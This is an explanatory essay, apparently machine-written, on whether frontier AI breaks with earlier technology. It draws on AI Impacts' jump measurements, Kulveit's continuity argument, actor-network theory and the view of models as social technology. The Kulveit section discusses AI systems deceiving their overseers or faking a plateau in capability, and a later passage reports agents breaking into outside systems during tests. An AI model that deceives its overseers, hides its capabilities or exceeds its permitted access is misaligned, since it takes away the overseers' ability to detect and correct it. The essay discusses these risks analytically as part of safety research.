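# Is Frontier AI a Break with Earlier Technology?

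## What counts as a break with earlier technology

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years. Most frontier systems have at their core a large language model, a statistical model that developers train on very large bodies of text to predict and produce text, and then train further to carry out tasks such as answering questions or writing software. The model picks its words using a vast number of numerical values set during training, not rules written by a programmer. Developers find out what the model can do afterwards, largely by testing it. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can draft a letter, as a chatbot can, and also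 look up the address, send the letter and act on the reply.

Scholars disagree about whether frontier AI systems belong with earlier technologies and institutions or break with them. Some of that disagreement is about AI itself, but some arises because people use the word "discontinuous" for at least three different claims.

### Three claims behind one word

People mean different things when they call frontier AI a break with earlier technology. Some mean a jump in a trend, where performance on some measure is far above what earlier growth would have produced by that date. Some mean a difference in kind, where frontier AI has a property or relation that earlier technologies lacked, however much or little it has of their properties. Others mean that existing institutions cannot cope, because the laws, agencies and professional habits that handled earlier technologies fail with this one. Evidence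 for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another, but each can be true without the others.

The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, was a jump in size but otherwise not much of a break with earlier ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of work by the research group AI Impacts, reports that it weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, or roughly 400 years of growth in ship size at the earlier rate. It was still a ship with sails and steam engines. It ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. When it hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair, but it seems to have put little other strain on existing institutions.

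Penicillin is closer to the opposite case. It came from a living mould, whereas the standard syphilis drug before it was a synthetic arsenic compound, so one can fairly argue that it was different in kind. Yet Grace found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis cases or deaths. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and the older drug seems to have worked nearly as well on patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take. Doctors, pharmacies and hospitals adopted it without having to change fundamentally.

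Institutions can fail even when growth follows a smooth curve and the problem is familiar. Suppose ordinary influenza breaks out in a region with 10,000 hospital beds, and the number of patients who need a bed starts at 100 and doubles every week. Doctors have known the disease for generations and the growth rate never changes, but the beds run out in the seventh week. One week before they run out, half of them are still empty.

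An argument in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts against separating the claims this sharply. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work in general.) It holds that an important new property should also produce a jump on some older and broader measure. If an AI system suddenly had a trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit should jump too. This is plausible for properties that take effect at once, but weaker for those that work slowly, as the printing press seems to have done. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the time it took European book production to double fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press arrived, but the jump at the date of the invention was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.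 A difference in kind may therefore appear in the data as a change in growth rate, which anyone looking only for jumps would miss.

### Steep slopes and true steps

Even "jump" is ambiguous, because it can mean a real gap or a very steep climb. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, distinguishes them with two drawings of a cliff. One is the Heaviside step function, which goes from 0 to 1 with no values in between. The other is a curve so steep that it looks the same at low resolution, but it passes through every value on the way up.

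The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, shows how a steep change differs from a true step. The function is 1 / (1 + e^(−kt)), where t is time and k sets the steepness. It climbs from 1% to 99% of its full height in about 9.2/k. Doubling k halves that time, but no finite k reduces it to zero, as a true step would require.

Kulveit argues that the window matters even if it is very short, because there are systems inside it. A persistent fear in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is that the first system able to deceive its overseers will also be able to defeat them. If deceptive ability grows continuously, an incompetent deceiver will come before a competent one. Developers who keep testing a model for deception during training would catch it deceiving badly. They could then try out remedies on a system that is not yet dangerous, slow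 the training down, or use a system they have managed to align to help with the next. If the ability instead arrives in a true step, developers go from a model that cannot deceive to one whose deception they cannot catch, and what they learned from earlier models may not apply to it.

Kulveit cautions that continuity does not solve alignment. People could align each individual system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

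In the discussion under the post, one commenter questioned the practical value of the distinction. Suppose a new training algorithm takes a system from nothing to the level of a preschool child on the first day, and far beyond any human on the second. That is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but the commenter asked what use the in-between systems would be if they existed only for an afternoon. Kulveit replied that a developer still chooses whether to continue training past human level, and that sensible oversight, perhaps introduced after a smaller AI disaster, would stop the training in time. The commenter thought that even a year or two would be too short to solve hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause. Another participant added that a misaligned system might fake a plateau.

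Kulveit's reply holds only where somebody is watching the right variable and is free to stop. This condition suggests comparing how long a change takes with how long a given person or body needs to respond. An engineer can halt a training run within minutes, but a legislature may need years to pass a statute. A two-year climb is therefore gradual for the engineer and, in practice, sudden for the legislature, which is one way a smooth trend can lead to institutional failure.

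The rate of progress can also jump while the level changes smoothly. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a jump in either as a discontinuity, and uses world output over the last 10,000 years to show how hard such jumps are to distinguish from fast growth. On a scale of millennia, the industrial revolution seems to come from nowhere. But the whole series fits a single hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, and on that reading the industrial revolution was very fast growth rather than a break.

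### Measuring a jump

Researchers need a way to measure the size of a jump that works for ships, cables and chess programs alike. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures it in years, based on how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that actually passed gives a jump of 95 years.

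Many technological measures grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For these, let g be the yearly growth factor (1.10 for growth of 10%). After t years of normal growth a value has multiplied by g^t. To find how many years early an observed value has arrived, set g^t equal to the observed value divided by the value expected for that date, and solve for t:

years of progress = log(observed / expected) / log(yearly growth factor)

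If a quantity grows by 10% a year and an invention reaches four times the expected value, the invention is worth about 14.5 years of progress (log 4 / log 1.10). The expected value keeps rising during years without progress, so a field that stalls for a decade and then catches up to the trend all at once has not jumped.

The result depends heavily on how fast the field was moving already:

| Earlier growth per year | Years of progress in a fourfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
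|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 14.5 | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 3.4 | 58 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1,024 times |

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals a hundred years or more. A field that doubles its performance every year could improve a hundredfold overnight without making even a moderate jump, since that is less than seven years of progress at its usual rate. So a report that a fast-moving technology has shown no large jumps may be accurate even if the absolute changes were enormous.

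The formula also fails when the expected value is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a scooter brand. On the first day of production, the number of those scooters in the world went from zero to one, which the formula would count as infinitely many years of progress. The group treats such firsts separately, which is sensible for a study of trends, but it means that a technology found to show "no jump" may still have a property with no earlier trend.

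### The same invention on another measure

Whether an invention counts as a jump also depends on what we measure. The clearest example is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for a few weeks in 1858. Until then, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable at 2,085 years of progress at once, among the largest jumps in the collection. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that pace, 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, and Grace points out that anything longer would have arrived sooner by sea. The cable was therefore a jump for short messages, such as a merchant's price report, but not for long documents.

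The size of a jump depends on what is compared and which measure is used. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, New York's Singer Building of 1908 is a jump of 383 years among buildings, meaning structures that people occupy. It did not hold the record among all structures, since the Eiffel Tower had been far taller for nearly twenty years. The tower itself is a jump of about 10,000 years against the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years against those still standing at the time, because several old church spires had come down. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the 1793 gin was a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but doubts that there was a large jump in cost. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it is not clear that they were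 a cheaper way to make an explosion.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) puts optical fibre 27 years ahead of the trend if earlier progress was exponential, but finds no jump above ten years if the exponent was itself growing exponentially. The group prefers the second curve because it fits better, though a sceptic could fairly answer that some curve will always fit once the data are in. The page also carries a notice of uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks do not change its conclusion. The choice of horizontal axis matters too, and Kulveit remarks that the leap made by the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time.

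The idea of a jump is still meaningful, but a claim about one is incomplete until it names a measure and gives a reason to care about it. AI Impacts excludes contrived measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Kulveit grants that some curves will show jumps and says the real dispute is about the dimensions that matter. On the other side, a commenter reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects that some curves will look smooth in hindsight but doubts that they will be the ones with the most practical impact.

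### Who holds what, and what depends on it

Several groups argue for continuity, for different reasons. Sociologists who draw on Michel Callon and Bruno Latour see any large system as a web of small links. Henry Farrell and colleagues class large AI models with markets and bureaucracies. Classical realists expect rivalry among states to absorb AI as it has absorbed earlier weapons, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect adoption to be slow. Those who expect a break argue from capability, control, or both. Yudkowsky is the best known, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his 2008 argument that self-improving AI should either fizzle out or explode. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects very fast but continuous progress, as Kulveit roughly does, and both think it dangerous even if it is continuous.

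The answer affects whether people can extend existing law, safety engineering and diplomacy to AI or must replace them, and each of the three claims matters differently to these fields. Liability law holds a maker or a user responsible for what a product did. That approach still works for a product that is merely much better, but it might not work for one that differs in kind, such as one that acts on its own. Safety engineers learn from the failures of weaker versions, so a true step in capability would be worst for them, because it would leave no weaker versions worth studying. Diplomats need time above all, so rapid but continuous progress may be as bad for them as a step.

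Kulveit argues that smooth progress in the technology is closer to a reason for changing institutions than for leaving them as they are. People who expect a sudden leap usually picture it happening in a political world much like today's. If powerful systems instead arrive gradually, politics and ordinary life will have become unfamiliar well before the most powerful ones exist, and intuitions formed under present institutions may be a poor guide by then.

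## Network sociology: large systems as many small links

The French sociologists Callon and Latour distrusted the impression that large actors are different in kind from small ones, as a frontier AI company can seem to be from the people who use its products. In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981), they asked how some actors become so much bigger than others, without deciding in advance which ones are big. They argued that actors build their own scale and that sociologists should watch them do it. The essay laid the basis for actor-network theory, which explains power and size by the links among people and things.

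In this theory, an actor is anything that affects what others do, including objects. *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, uses a drug molecule as its example. The molecule behaves differently in a laboratory, a tablet and a patient's body, so any account of what it does must include its surroundings.

Sociologists had usually ranked social units by size, from individuals up through institutions and nations to global society, and treated each level as the context for the one below. *Networks* quotes Callon and Latour's complaint that sociologists "change their framework of analysis" when they move between small actors and large ones.

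### How an actor grows

Callon and Latour start with the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagines people without a government, who have good reason to fear one another and escape that fear by agreeing that one person will speak and act for them all. Callon and Latour notice that the sovereign is still an ordinary man with one body and one voice. His word counts for more because it now counts as everyone's, and he would have no more power than anyone else if his subjects stopped treating him as their spokesman. They extend this argument to companies, ministries and armies. They use the word "translation" for all the bargaining, calculation, persuasion and force by which one actor gains the right to speak or act for another.

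Callon and Latour use baboons to show why an agreement alone is a weak foundation for a state. Primatologists had found that baboons in a troop keep testing who will defer to whom and who will take whose side. A baboon has little except its own body and behaviour to hold an alliance together, so it has to keep renewing it. Hobbes's contract, between people with nothing but their word, fits baboons better than any human state. Human rulers have walls, uniforms, written laws and account books, which keep working while the ruler sleeps. In *We Have Never Been Modern*, Latour (1993) later mocked the idea of a state that rests on naked citizens and a contract, without "sword, blade, invoices, computers, files and palaces".

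The other source of size is the black box, an arrangement so settled that others rely on it without looking inside. *Opening Pandora's Black Box*, the introduction to Latour's 1987 textbook *Science in Action*, borrows the term from cybernetics, the study of control systems. When machinery is too complex to draw, cyberneticians draw a box and note only its inputs and outputs. A researcher in the book treats his computer and the double-helix structure of DNA this way, using both daily without repeating the disputes behind them. An actor grows by putting more of its relations into such boxes. The head of a large company could not run it if she had to renegotiate the electricity supply, the accounting rules and every employee's duties each morning.

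A black box in Callon and Latour's sense is something people have stopped examining, though its makers may understand it fully. People can start to question it again, and those who relied on it then lose power. The term is also used for AI models whose inner workings nobody understands, but "opaque" is a better word for those.

### The car plan that shrank Renault

The essay's modern example is a contest between Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, and the carmaker Renault. Callon's *Society in the Making* tells the story at more length. In the early 1970s EDF's engineers proposed an electric car, and their plan covered French society as well as the vehicle. They expected city dwellers to turn against noise, fumes and the car as a mark of status. Improved lead batteries would power public transport first. Fuel cells would later power private cars at up to 90 km/h, if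 somebody developed a catalyst that was safe and cheaper than platinum. Another company would build the motors and batteries, and a ministry would subsidise interested towns. Renault, which wanted to be Europe's largest carmaker again, would assemble the chassis and make the bodies.

EDF's plan reduced Renault to building car bodies. For about three years Renault could not counter it. Renault knew little electrochemistry, so it hired specialist laboratories, and the electrochemists at first agreed with EDF. Then the oil price jumped, and ordinary cars became much more expensive to run.

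EDF's plan failed for several reasons. The cheap catalysts soon became contaminated and made the fuel cells useless, which ended the prospect of a mass market. Renault's engineers showed that the zinc-air battery, another of EDF's hopes, was an uncertain project run by a handful of researchers. It would also need service stations all over the country to change the used electrolyte, and the engineers asked who would compete with the oil companies in that business. Meanwhile, the protests against cars had died down and a recession was coming. Renault argued that less polluting cars and better buses would deal with the remaining complaints. Traditional cars became respectable again, and Renault was once more a big company that made them.

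An observer in 1973 who judged EDF's strength by its allies would have thought the electric car almost unstoppable. Ministries, scientists, protesters and the price of oil all seemed to favor it, and few people were paying attention to the catalyst. This case is the essay's best evidence for treating an actor's size as lasting only as long as its links.

EDF's engineers forecast a post-industrial society, and the forecast helped EDF win allies and frighten rivals. The sociologist Alain Touraine described much the same future at the time. Callon contrasts this with Pierre Bourdieu's view that people would go on using goods such as cars to compete for status, which was roughly the position of Renault's engineers. Claims that AI breaks with everything before it may attract investors and governments in the same way that EDF's forecast won allies. That is a reason to check the claims, but not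 to think them false. EDF's forecast failed because of chemistry and demand, and it would have been just as useful to EDF had it come true.

### What size changes and what it leaves alone

In his 1993 book, Latour extends the argument from single companies to whole societies and asks whether modern societies differ in kind from others. He calls an association of people and things a "collective", and holds that every society is built from both. He starts by treating a nuclear power plant and a wood fire as equals, then finds that the power plant ties together far more people and things. He concludes that the differences are "sizeable, but they are only of size". He thinks cultural relativists are wrong to ignore such differences, and believers in Western reason are wrong to turn them into a Great Divide between modern people and everyone else.

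Latour uses a story from Plutarch to illustrate how a society gains size. Archimedes told King Hiero of Syracuse that any force, however slight, could move any weight, and Hiero asked for proof. Archimedes chose a three-masted ship that many men had laboured to drag ashore, and put passengers and freight on board. Then he sat at a distance and pulled it smoothly towards him with compound pulleys. Hiero at once ordered engines for siege warfare. Latour argues that until then a king represented the multitude but was no stronger for it, and social forces could overpower him, whereas the pulley allowed one man to be physically stronger than a crowd.

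Plutarch adds that Archimedes thought engineering vulgar and refused to leave a treatise on his machines. Latour stresses this detail. When people no longer see the connection between geometry and the king's power, mathematics seems to come from a higher world and the new strength of Syracuse looks like a miracle. He thinks modern people make the same mistake about themselves. They see enormous effects, lose track of the chain of small steps behind them, and conclude that they must have a special kind of mind.

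Even a railway that seems global because it runs from Madrid to Berlin is made up of sleepers, workers, stations and ticket machines, each in a particular place, and it cannot take a traveller to a village unless someone has paid to build a branch line there. Latour extends this to scientific facts, which he compares to frozen fish because they can travel anywhere as long as the cold chain is unbroken. People can verify gravitation everywhere if they have the instruments and the training. Big organisations work in the same way. Someone who walks through IBM, or follows a bar of soap through the world market, only ever meets a few people at a time, with their invoices and conversations. Markets interest Latour here because people easily imagine that they run by themselves. People tend to talk about AI in the same way, and some scholars class it with markets as a social technology, meaning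 a systematic way of organising relations among people.

Latour accepts that size matters. A collective with longer networks can dominate others, outlast them and act further away, and it needs more people and things to hold it together. But he denies that it is made of different stuff, or that "the market" or "the state" occupies a higher level above ordinary interactions. He also denies that a long network ever stops needing upkeep. When he writes of a continuous path from the local to the global, he means that an investigator can follow it link by link without crossing into another realm. A network could grow tenfold overnight and still be continuous in this sense, so his argument should not reassure anyone worried about a jump in capability.

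Network sociology also gives weaker grounds than it seems to for denying differences in kind. In Latour's own example, no king of Syracuse could draw on the laws of proportion before the pulleys, and Latour describes the episode as the entry of a new type of nonhuman into the collective. His baboon comparison relies on a similar contrast between baboons, which have almost nothing durable to hold an alliance together, and people, who have plenty. So one can accept everything he says about the Great Divide and still think that frontier AI adds a new relation to the world.

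### Following one model's links

When a tenant uses an OpenAI model through ChatGPT to draft a letter to her landlord, her request goes to a data centre, where chips compute the reply. Nvidia designs many such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The chips need electricity and cooling while they run, so they are also linked to a grid operator and a power station.

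The model can write the letter because its training text included letters, legal guides and forum complaints, most of them written by people who had no such use in mind. Human raters then marked the better of the model's answers, and the developer used those judgements to train it further. The data centre depends on contracts. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of companies working together for mutual benefit while remaining what other researchers have called "frenemies". The tenant is also a link, because her subscription covers part of the cost.

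Nowhere does this path climb to a separate level called AI. Each link has an address, an owner or a price, and each could break:

| Link | How it could break | Effect on a model already in use | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | An export ban or a stoppage at a factory | Small at first, while installed chips last | Delays training |
| Power | A grid failure, or a town's refusal of a new connection | A failure stops service at that site once backup runs out; a refusal only limits growth | Limits where and when training can happen |
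| Training text | A court ruling, or publishers who block copying | Usually none, unless a court orders the model's withdrawal | Less text, or more expensive text |
| Human raters | A strike, or a contractor who quits | None | Slower or poorer further training |
| Cloud contract | A partner who leaves or changes the terms | Stops service until the developer finds other computers | Delays training |
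| Users | Cancelled subscriptions, or employers who ban the product | None on the model; less income for the developer | Harder to finance |

Half of these links matter little once the model exists. Renault could leave EDF's plan and take its factories with it, but a writer cannot remove her sentences from a trained model, where they survive mainly as tiny adjustments to its numerical values. The raters cannot withdraw their judgements either. If the developer publishes the values, anyone with suitable chips can run the model, which then no longer depends on the cloud contract or even on the developer's survival. It is less clear whether this is new. The contributors to a printed encyclopaedia cannot recall it from people's shelves, although an encyclopaedia, unlike a model, cannot produce new text for its readers.

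### Who is assembling the network

Tracing the model from a tenant's letter doesn't show much about who arranged the links or who profits from them. Vertesi and colleagues start with those questions. They combine actor-network theory with the work of Manuel Castells, a sociologist who studied how Rupert Murdoch built his media empire. Castells thought the greatest power in an information society belongs to those who can set up a network and draw others into it on their terms. Vertesi and colleagues see this kind of power in what they call the Project of AI. Cloud companies used to deal with other technology firms through arm's-length contracts. Now they partner with, invest in or buy companies at every layer, from chips and computing to models and software tools. In Callon and Latour's terms, they are trying to close the boxes before anyone else can open them. A cloud company that owns a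 stake in a model developer has less reason to cut it off.

Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, trace a network of ideas, investors and state contracts. Their main evidence is *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg that looks forward to technology helping the rich escape democratic taxation. Peter Thiel, an investor who backed OpenAI and built the data-analysis company Palantir, has called it the most influential book he has read. The evidence for the book's importance is thin, as Gane and Burrows acknowledge, and they claim only an affinity between its ideas and later events, not that one caused the other. Thiel's preface to the 2020 edition fits their account badly, since he describes AI as a centralising technology that suits the state. Gane and Burrows regard this as provocation and point instead to what he has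 funded.

The contracts are better evidence. Britain's National Health Service signed a contract with Palantir initially worth £330 million, and later reports put its potential value at £500 million. Gane and Burrows describe a sequence in which a public body installs a private system, comes to depend on it, and only then gets democratic oversight. Palantir's software is not a frontier model, so the case concerns how such dependencies form more than anything specific to the newest AI. This fits their summary: "What is new is not the ideology but its operationalization at scale."

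Vertesi and colleagues would regard the question of whether AI is a new kind of thing as a trap, which they call the ontological decoy. They argue that debates about what AI really is can never end, because companies gain from keeping the word vague, and that these debates draw attention away from the money and the infrastructure. They have a point about vagueness, since from 2023 researchers, charities and entrepreneurs felt pressure to present their work as being about AI to get funds. But that doesn't make every question about the technology a distraction. EDF gained from optimism about cheap catalysts, but whether the catalysts lasted was still a matter of fact. Whether a model can carry out a given task and whether its operator can stop it are also matters of fact, whoever profits from the discussion.

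Latour also complains in his book that such critics turn a nervous businessman, a tinkering engineer and a stuttering politician into Capitalism or Technology, a total system that nobody can take apart. The critics then feel powerless against something they have partly made up. The capitalized name "The Project of AI" runs this risk. Vertesi and colleagues mostly avoid it by insisting that people can still contest such networks while builders are assembling them, if they aim at the whole arrangement and not just one company or product.

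### People, things and who gets left out

Callon writes that EDF's catalysts refused to play their part, which describes them as actors. Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, objected to this way of writing. They criticized Latour's work on automatic door closers and Callon's study of a fishery, which treated scallops as parties to a negotiation with marine biologists. They pointed out that a sociologist has no independent way of knowing what scallops do. If she takes the biologists' word for it, she defers to the authority she set out to examine. If she instead studies what the biologists say as a human activity, the scallops are no longer actors in her account.

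Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, describe the charge against them as one of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, and claim that their approach is the only way out of the position their critics have put them in. Their reasoning, which also appears in Latour's book, is that neither nature nor society can explain the other, because each takes shape in the work that joins them. Syracuse with Archimedes' machines on its walls, for example, was already a different society. This answers the charge of determinism reasonably well, but it helps less with the problem of evidence, because Callon still needs an electrochemist to tell him about the catalysts. A sociologist who lists a frontier model among her actors has the same problem, since most of what she can say about its behaviour will come from its developers' tests unless she learns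 to test it herself.

This approach has a further drawback for the dispute about AI. Callon says that, for the electric car, an activist for public transport is just as important as a rechargeable lead battery. Treating the two alike does no harm when asking whether the car will sell, since either could prevent that. But it makes it harder to tell whether a frontier model is more like the battery or the activist, because the approach sets that contrast aside from the start. Defenders can reply that they only postpone the contrast, but they would then have to explain at some point how to restore it.

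The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a different objection in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He argued that sociologists of technology describe in detail how an invention came about but say little about how it then affects people's lives and the distribution of power. In his view, they study the groups that influenced the design, overlook those that had no say in it, and offer no standard for judging the result. Winner was criticizing social constructivism broadly. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, which starts from an earlier version of his critique, treats actor-network theory as a separate variety, so a criticism of one approach may not apply to the other.

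His point about missing people does apply here. An investigator who starts in the boardroom may never reach the raters, and one who starts with the tenant may never reach a translator who has lost clients. Vertesi and colleagues do ask who gains and who loses, as do Gane and Burrows. But they take that question from political economy, and could have followed every link in the network without asking it.

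### Whether the method could register a break

Latour analyzes a king, a railway, IBM and the market for soap as networks. If frontier AI can also be analyzed as one, we have not learned much, since it is hard to think of anything that could not be.

Latour's own accounts strengthen this worry because they present the theory as a method. Latour (1999), in an essay on Louis Pasteur's laboratory, asks readers to put aside their belief in a real difference between small and large actors "for a time", at least while they read the paper. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) has a professor tell a student that the theory is about how to study things, not what any particular link is. Being able to describe frontier AI as a network therefore does not show that it is continuous with earlier technology. The 1993 claim that the differences are only of size goes beyond the method, so it needs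 separate evidence in each new case.

An investigator who follows links can record new ones as they form, as long as they don't assume them at the start. Suppose a hospital begins to use a model to draft discharge letters. In the first year, an outage delays the doctors by an hour. Five years later, the hospital no longer sets aside staff time for letters, the younger doctors have never written one unaided, and the same outage keeps patients from going home. The model may not have changed, but the dependency is new. Someone who visited the hospital each year could say when it formed and who could still have undone it. A theorist who had already decided that AI changes everything, or nothing, would have no reason to make those visits. Gane and Burrows worry that people notice the consequences of AI only after they have come to depend on it, and keeping records like these over several years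 is about the most practical way to address that.

The reply seems right, but it leaves the investigator with a list of new links and no way to rank them. To call one of them a break, she needs a standard from elsewhere, such as whether people can still reverse the dependency, or whether the new actor does something no earlier one could. She also needs enough time to observe the links as they form. Yearly visits are frequent enough to follow a dependency that takes five years to form, but would miss one that formed in a month.

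Opaque models raise a difficulty that Callon and Latour's examples do not prepare us for. Renault could reopen EDF's plan because people had put each part there and could argue about it. Nobody placed the connections inside a large language model one by one. An investigator can trace the links that lead into the model, from the chips, the text and the raters, and the links that lead out of it to the tenant and her landlord. Between them are numerical values that the model's developers can interpret only in part. The investigator cannot find out by tracing the outside links whether so many simple parts together produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the parts, as the physicist Philip Anderson argued about matter in "More Is Different".

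## Markets, bureaucracies and companies as precedents for AI

According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), the tenant who drafts her letter with ChatGPT is dealing with the many people whose writing and ratings went into it, rather than with a single machine. ChatGPT connects her to them, much as a market connects a coffee drinker to farmers she will never meet.

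The article, published in *Science*, argues that large models are a new cultural and social technology, and that people misunderstand them when they see them as developing agents. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or a library catalogue, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, also reworks that information so that very many people can coordinate. Large models do both, since they give people access to a huge store of human writing and can rework it on request, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain English.

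Farrell and colleagues set a high standard for agency. People and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They argue that a language model estimates which words are likely to follow which, and that it has no conception of truth and falsity and would not gain one from more training data and computing power. They allow that a future system might be an agent, since human brains show that this is possible. But they think worrying about this distracts from present questions, such as who profits from other people's writing.

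"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" was published in March 2025, and some parts of its argument have held up better than others. Models still depend on human writing and judgement. But developers now connect models to tools and let them work through long tasks, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. This doesn't show that the agents have a conception of truth, but it makes it harder to treat goal-directed systems as only a future concern.

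### What a price, a census and a model leave out

Nobody can grasp a whole economy or society in detail. Farrell and colleagues argue that markets, bureaucracies and models all address this problem by producing summaries that are useful but lossy, which they define as incomplete, selective and uninvertible. A summary is uninvertible if nobody can reconstruct the original from it. For example, three flats that rent for £900, £1,200 and £1,500 a month have the same average rent as three flats at £1,200 each, so someone who knows only the average cannot work out the individual rents.

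If a tenant pays £1,200 in rent, that price records a sum that she would pay and her landlord would accept. Together with other rents, it helps a builder judge whether a new block of flats would make money. The economist Friedrich Hayek valued prices because people like the builder can respond to them without knowing anything about the tenants' lives. But the rent doesn't show why she pays it. She may love the neighbourhood, or she may be stuck there because her ill mother lives next door. If rents rise by a tenth, the new figure doesn't show whether more people want to live in the city or a fire has destroyed some of the housing.

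On the census, a tenant ticks a box for households that rent from a private landlord. The government can then count such households the same way everywhere and decide where to spend money on housing. The category leaves out how much rent she pays, the damp in her bedroom and her reasons for staying.

A language model trained on tenants' letters, housing guides and online complaints preserves patterns in how tenants describe damp, which legal duties they cite and what tone they take. It mostly loses who wrote each letter, whether the complaint was true and what happened next, though it may repeat a widely copied passage word for word. As Farrell and colleagues point out, models tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data. If a tenant's town has an unusual rule about deposits, the model may give her the common rule instead, in equally confident prose.

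These omissions do the most harm when people forget them. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. The variables looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks were hardly watching.

Summaries can also favour some people over others. The historian William Cronon describes how the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical. A model's developer has similar opportunities when it chooses the training text and tells raters what counts as a good answer, and outsiders would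 find those choices harder to inspect than wheat.

The comparison helps identify errors and who gains from them, but it is much weaker evidence that models are not agents. A person's memory of a street is also incomplete and selective, and the street can't be reconstructed from it, yet people are agents. The case against treating models as agents therefore has to depend on the separate claims about truth and goals.

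### A Singularity that ended in 1918

Futurists use "Singularity" for a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and life changes beyond recognition. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the *Science* article's four authors, had claimed years earlier that the Singularity was already over. His 2010 blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* identifies it with the Industrial Revolution and dates its end to the close of 1918.

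Shalizi lists things people expect from the Singularity and finds each of them in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and long-range forecasts of it failed. One could add that railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance and time. People also built vast, inhuman systems for processing information, the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy, which kept drawing in more of the world. He says these systems have a "drive" to expand and apologises for the word. He thinks "agenda" or "purpose" would be worse because it would make something very strange sound like a person.

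The post is half a joke, and Shalizi introduces it as a "semi-crank pet notion". The economic historian Brad DeLong took it up, but he dates the transformation in two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, so 1918 falls well inside the second. A more basic disagreement comes from Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) argues that it would differ qualitatively from past advances, including the Industrial Revolution, because it would involve creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

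Shalizi's list mostly describes effects, whereas Vinge defines the Singularity by its cause, the creation of machines more intelligent than people. Steam engines and government ministries transformed human life in the nineteenth century, although no machine of the time could outthink people at everything. That century can therefore serve as a precedent for the scale of the upheaval, but not for superhuman machines. Anyone who expects AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution should also expect whole trades to disappear and governments to change almost beyond recognition.

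### Companies and states as artificial agents

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, also thinks a Singularity has already happened. He calls the transformation that modern states and corporations helped bring about "the First Singularity". But he reaches this view by treating states and corporations as artificial agents, which Farrell and colleagues regard as a tempting mistake.

Runciman, a political theorist, starts from the same book by Hobbes that Callon and Latour used to examine how one man comes to speak for everyone. Runciman is more interested in Hobbes's comparison of the state to an automaton, which moves by springs and wheels like a watch. Hobbes wanted a state that would work whether a clever person or a fool was in charge. On Runciman's reading, such a state is no more intelligent than the people in it, but it is an agent because it can act, and it does so on a scale that no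 person could manage.

Runciman adds that people can more or less copy modern states and companies from one place to another. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet both became prosperous under recognisably similar institutions. Ancient governments were much harder to transplant. This is why he thinks a modern state has more in common with a smart machine than with the Roman Empire.

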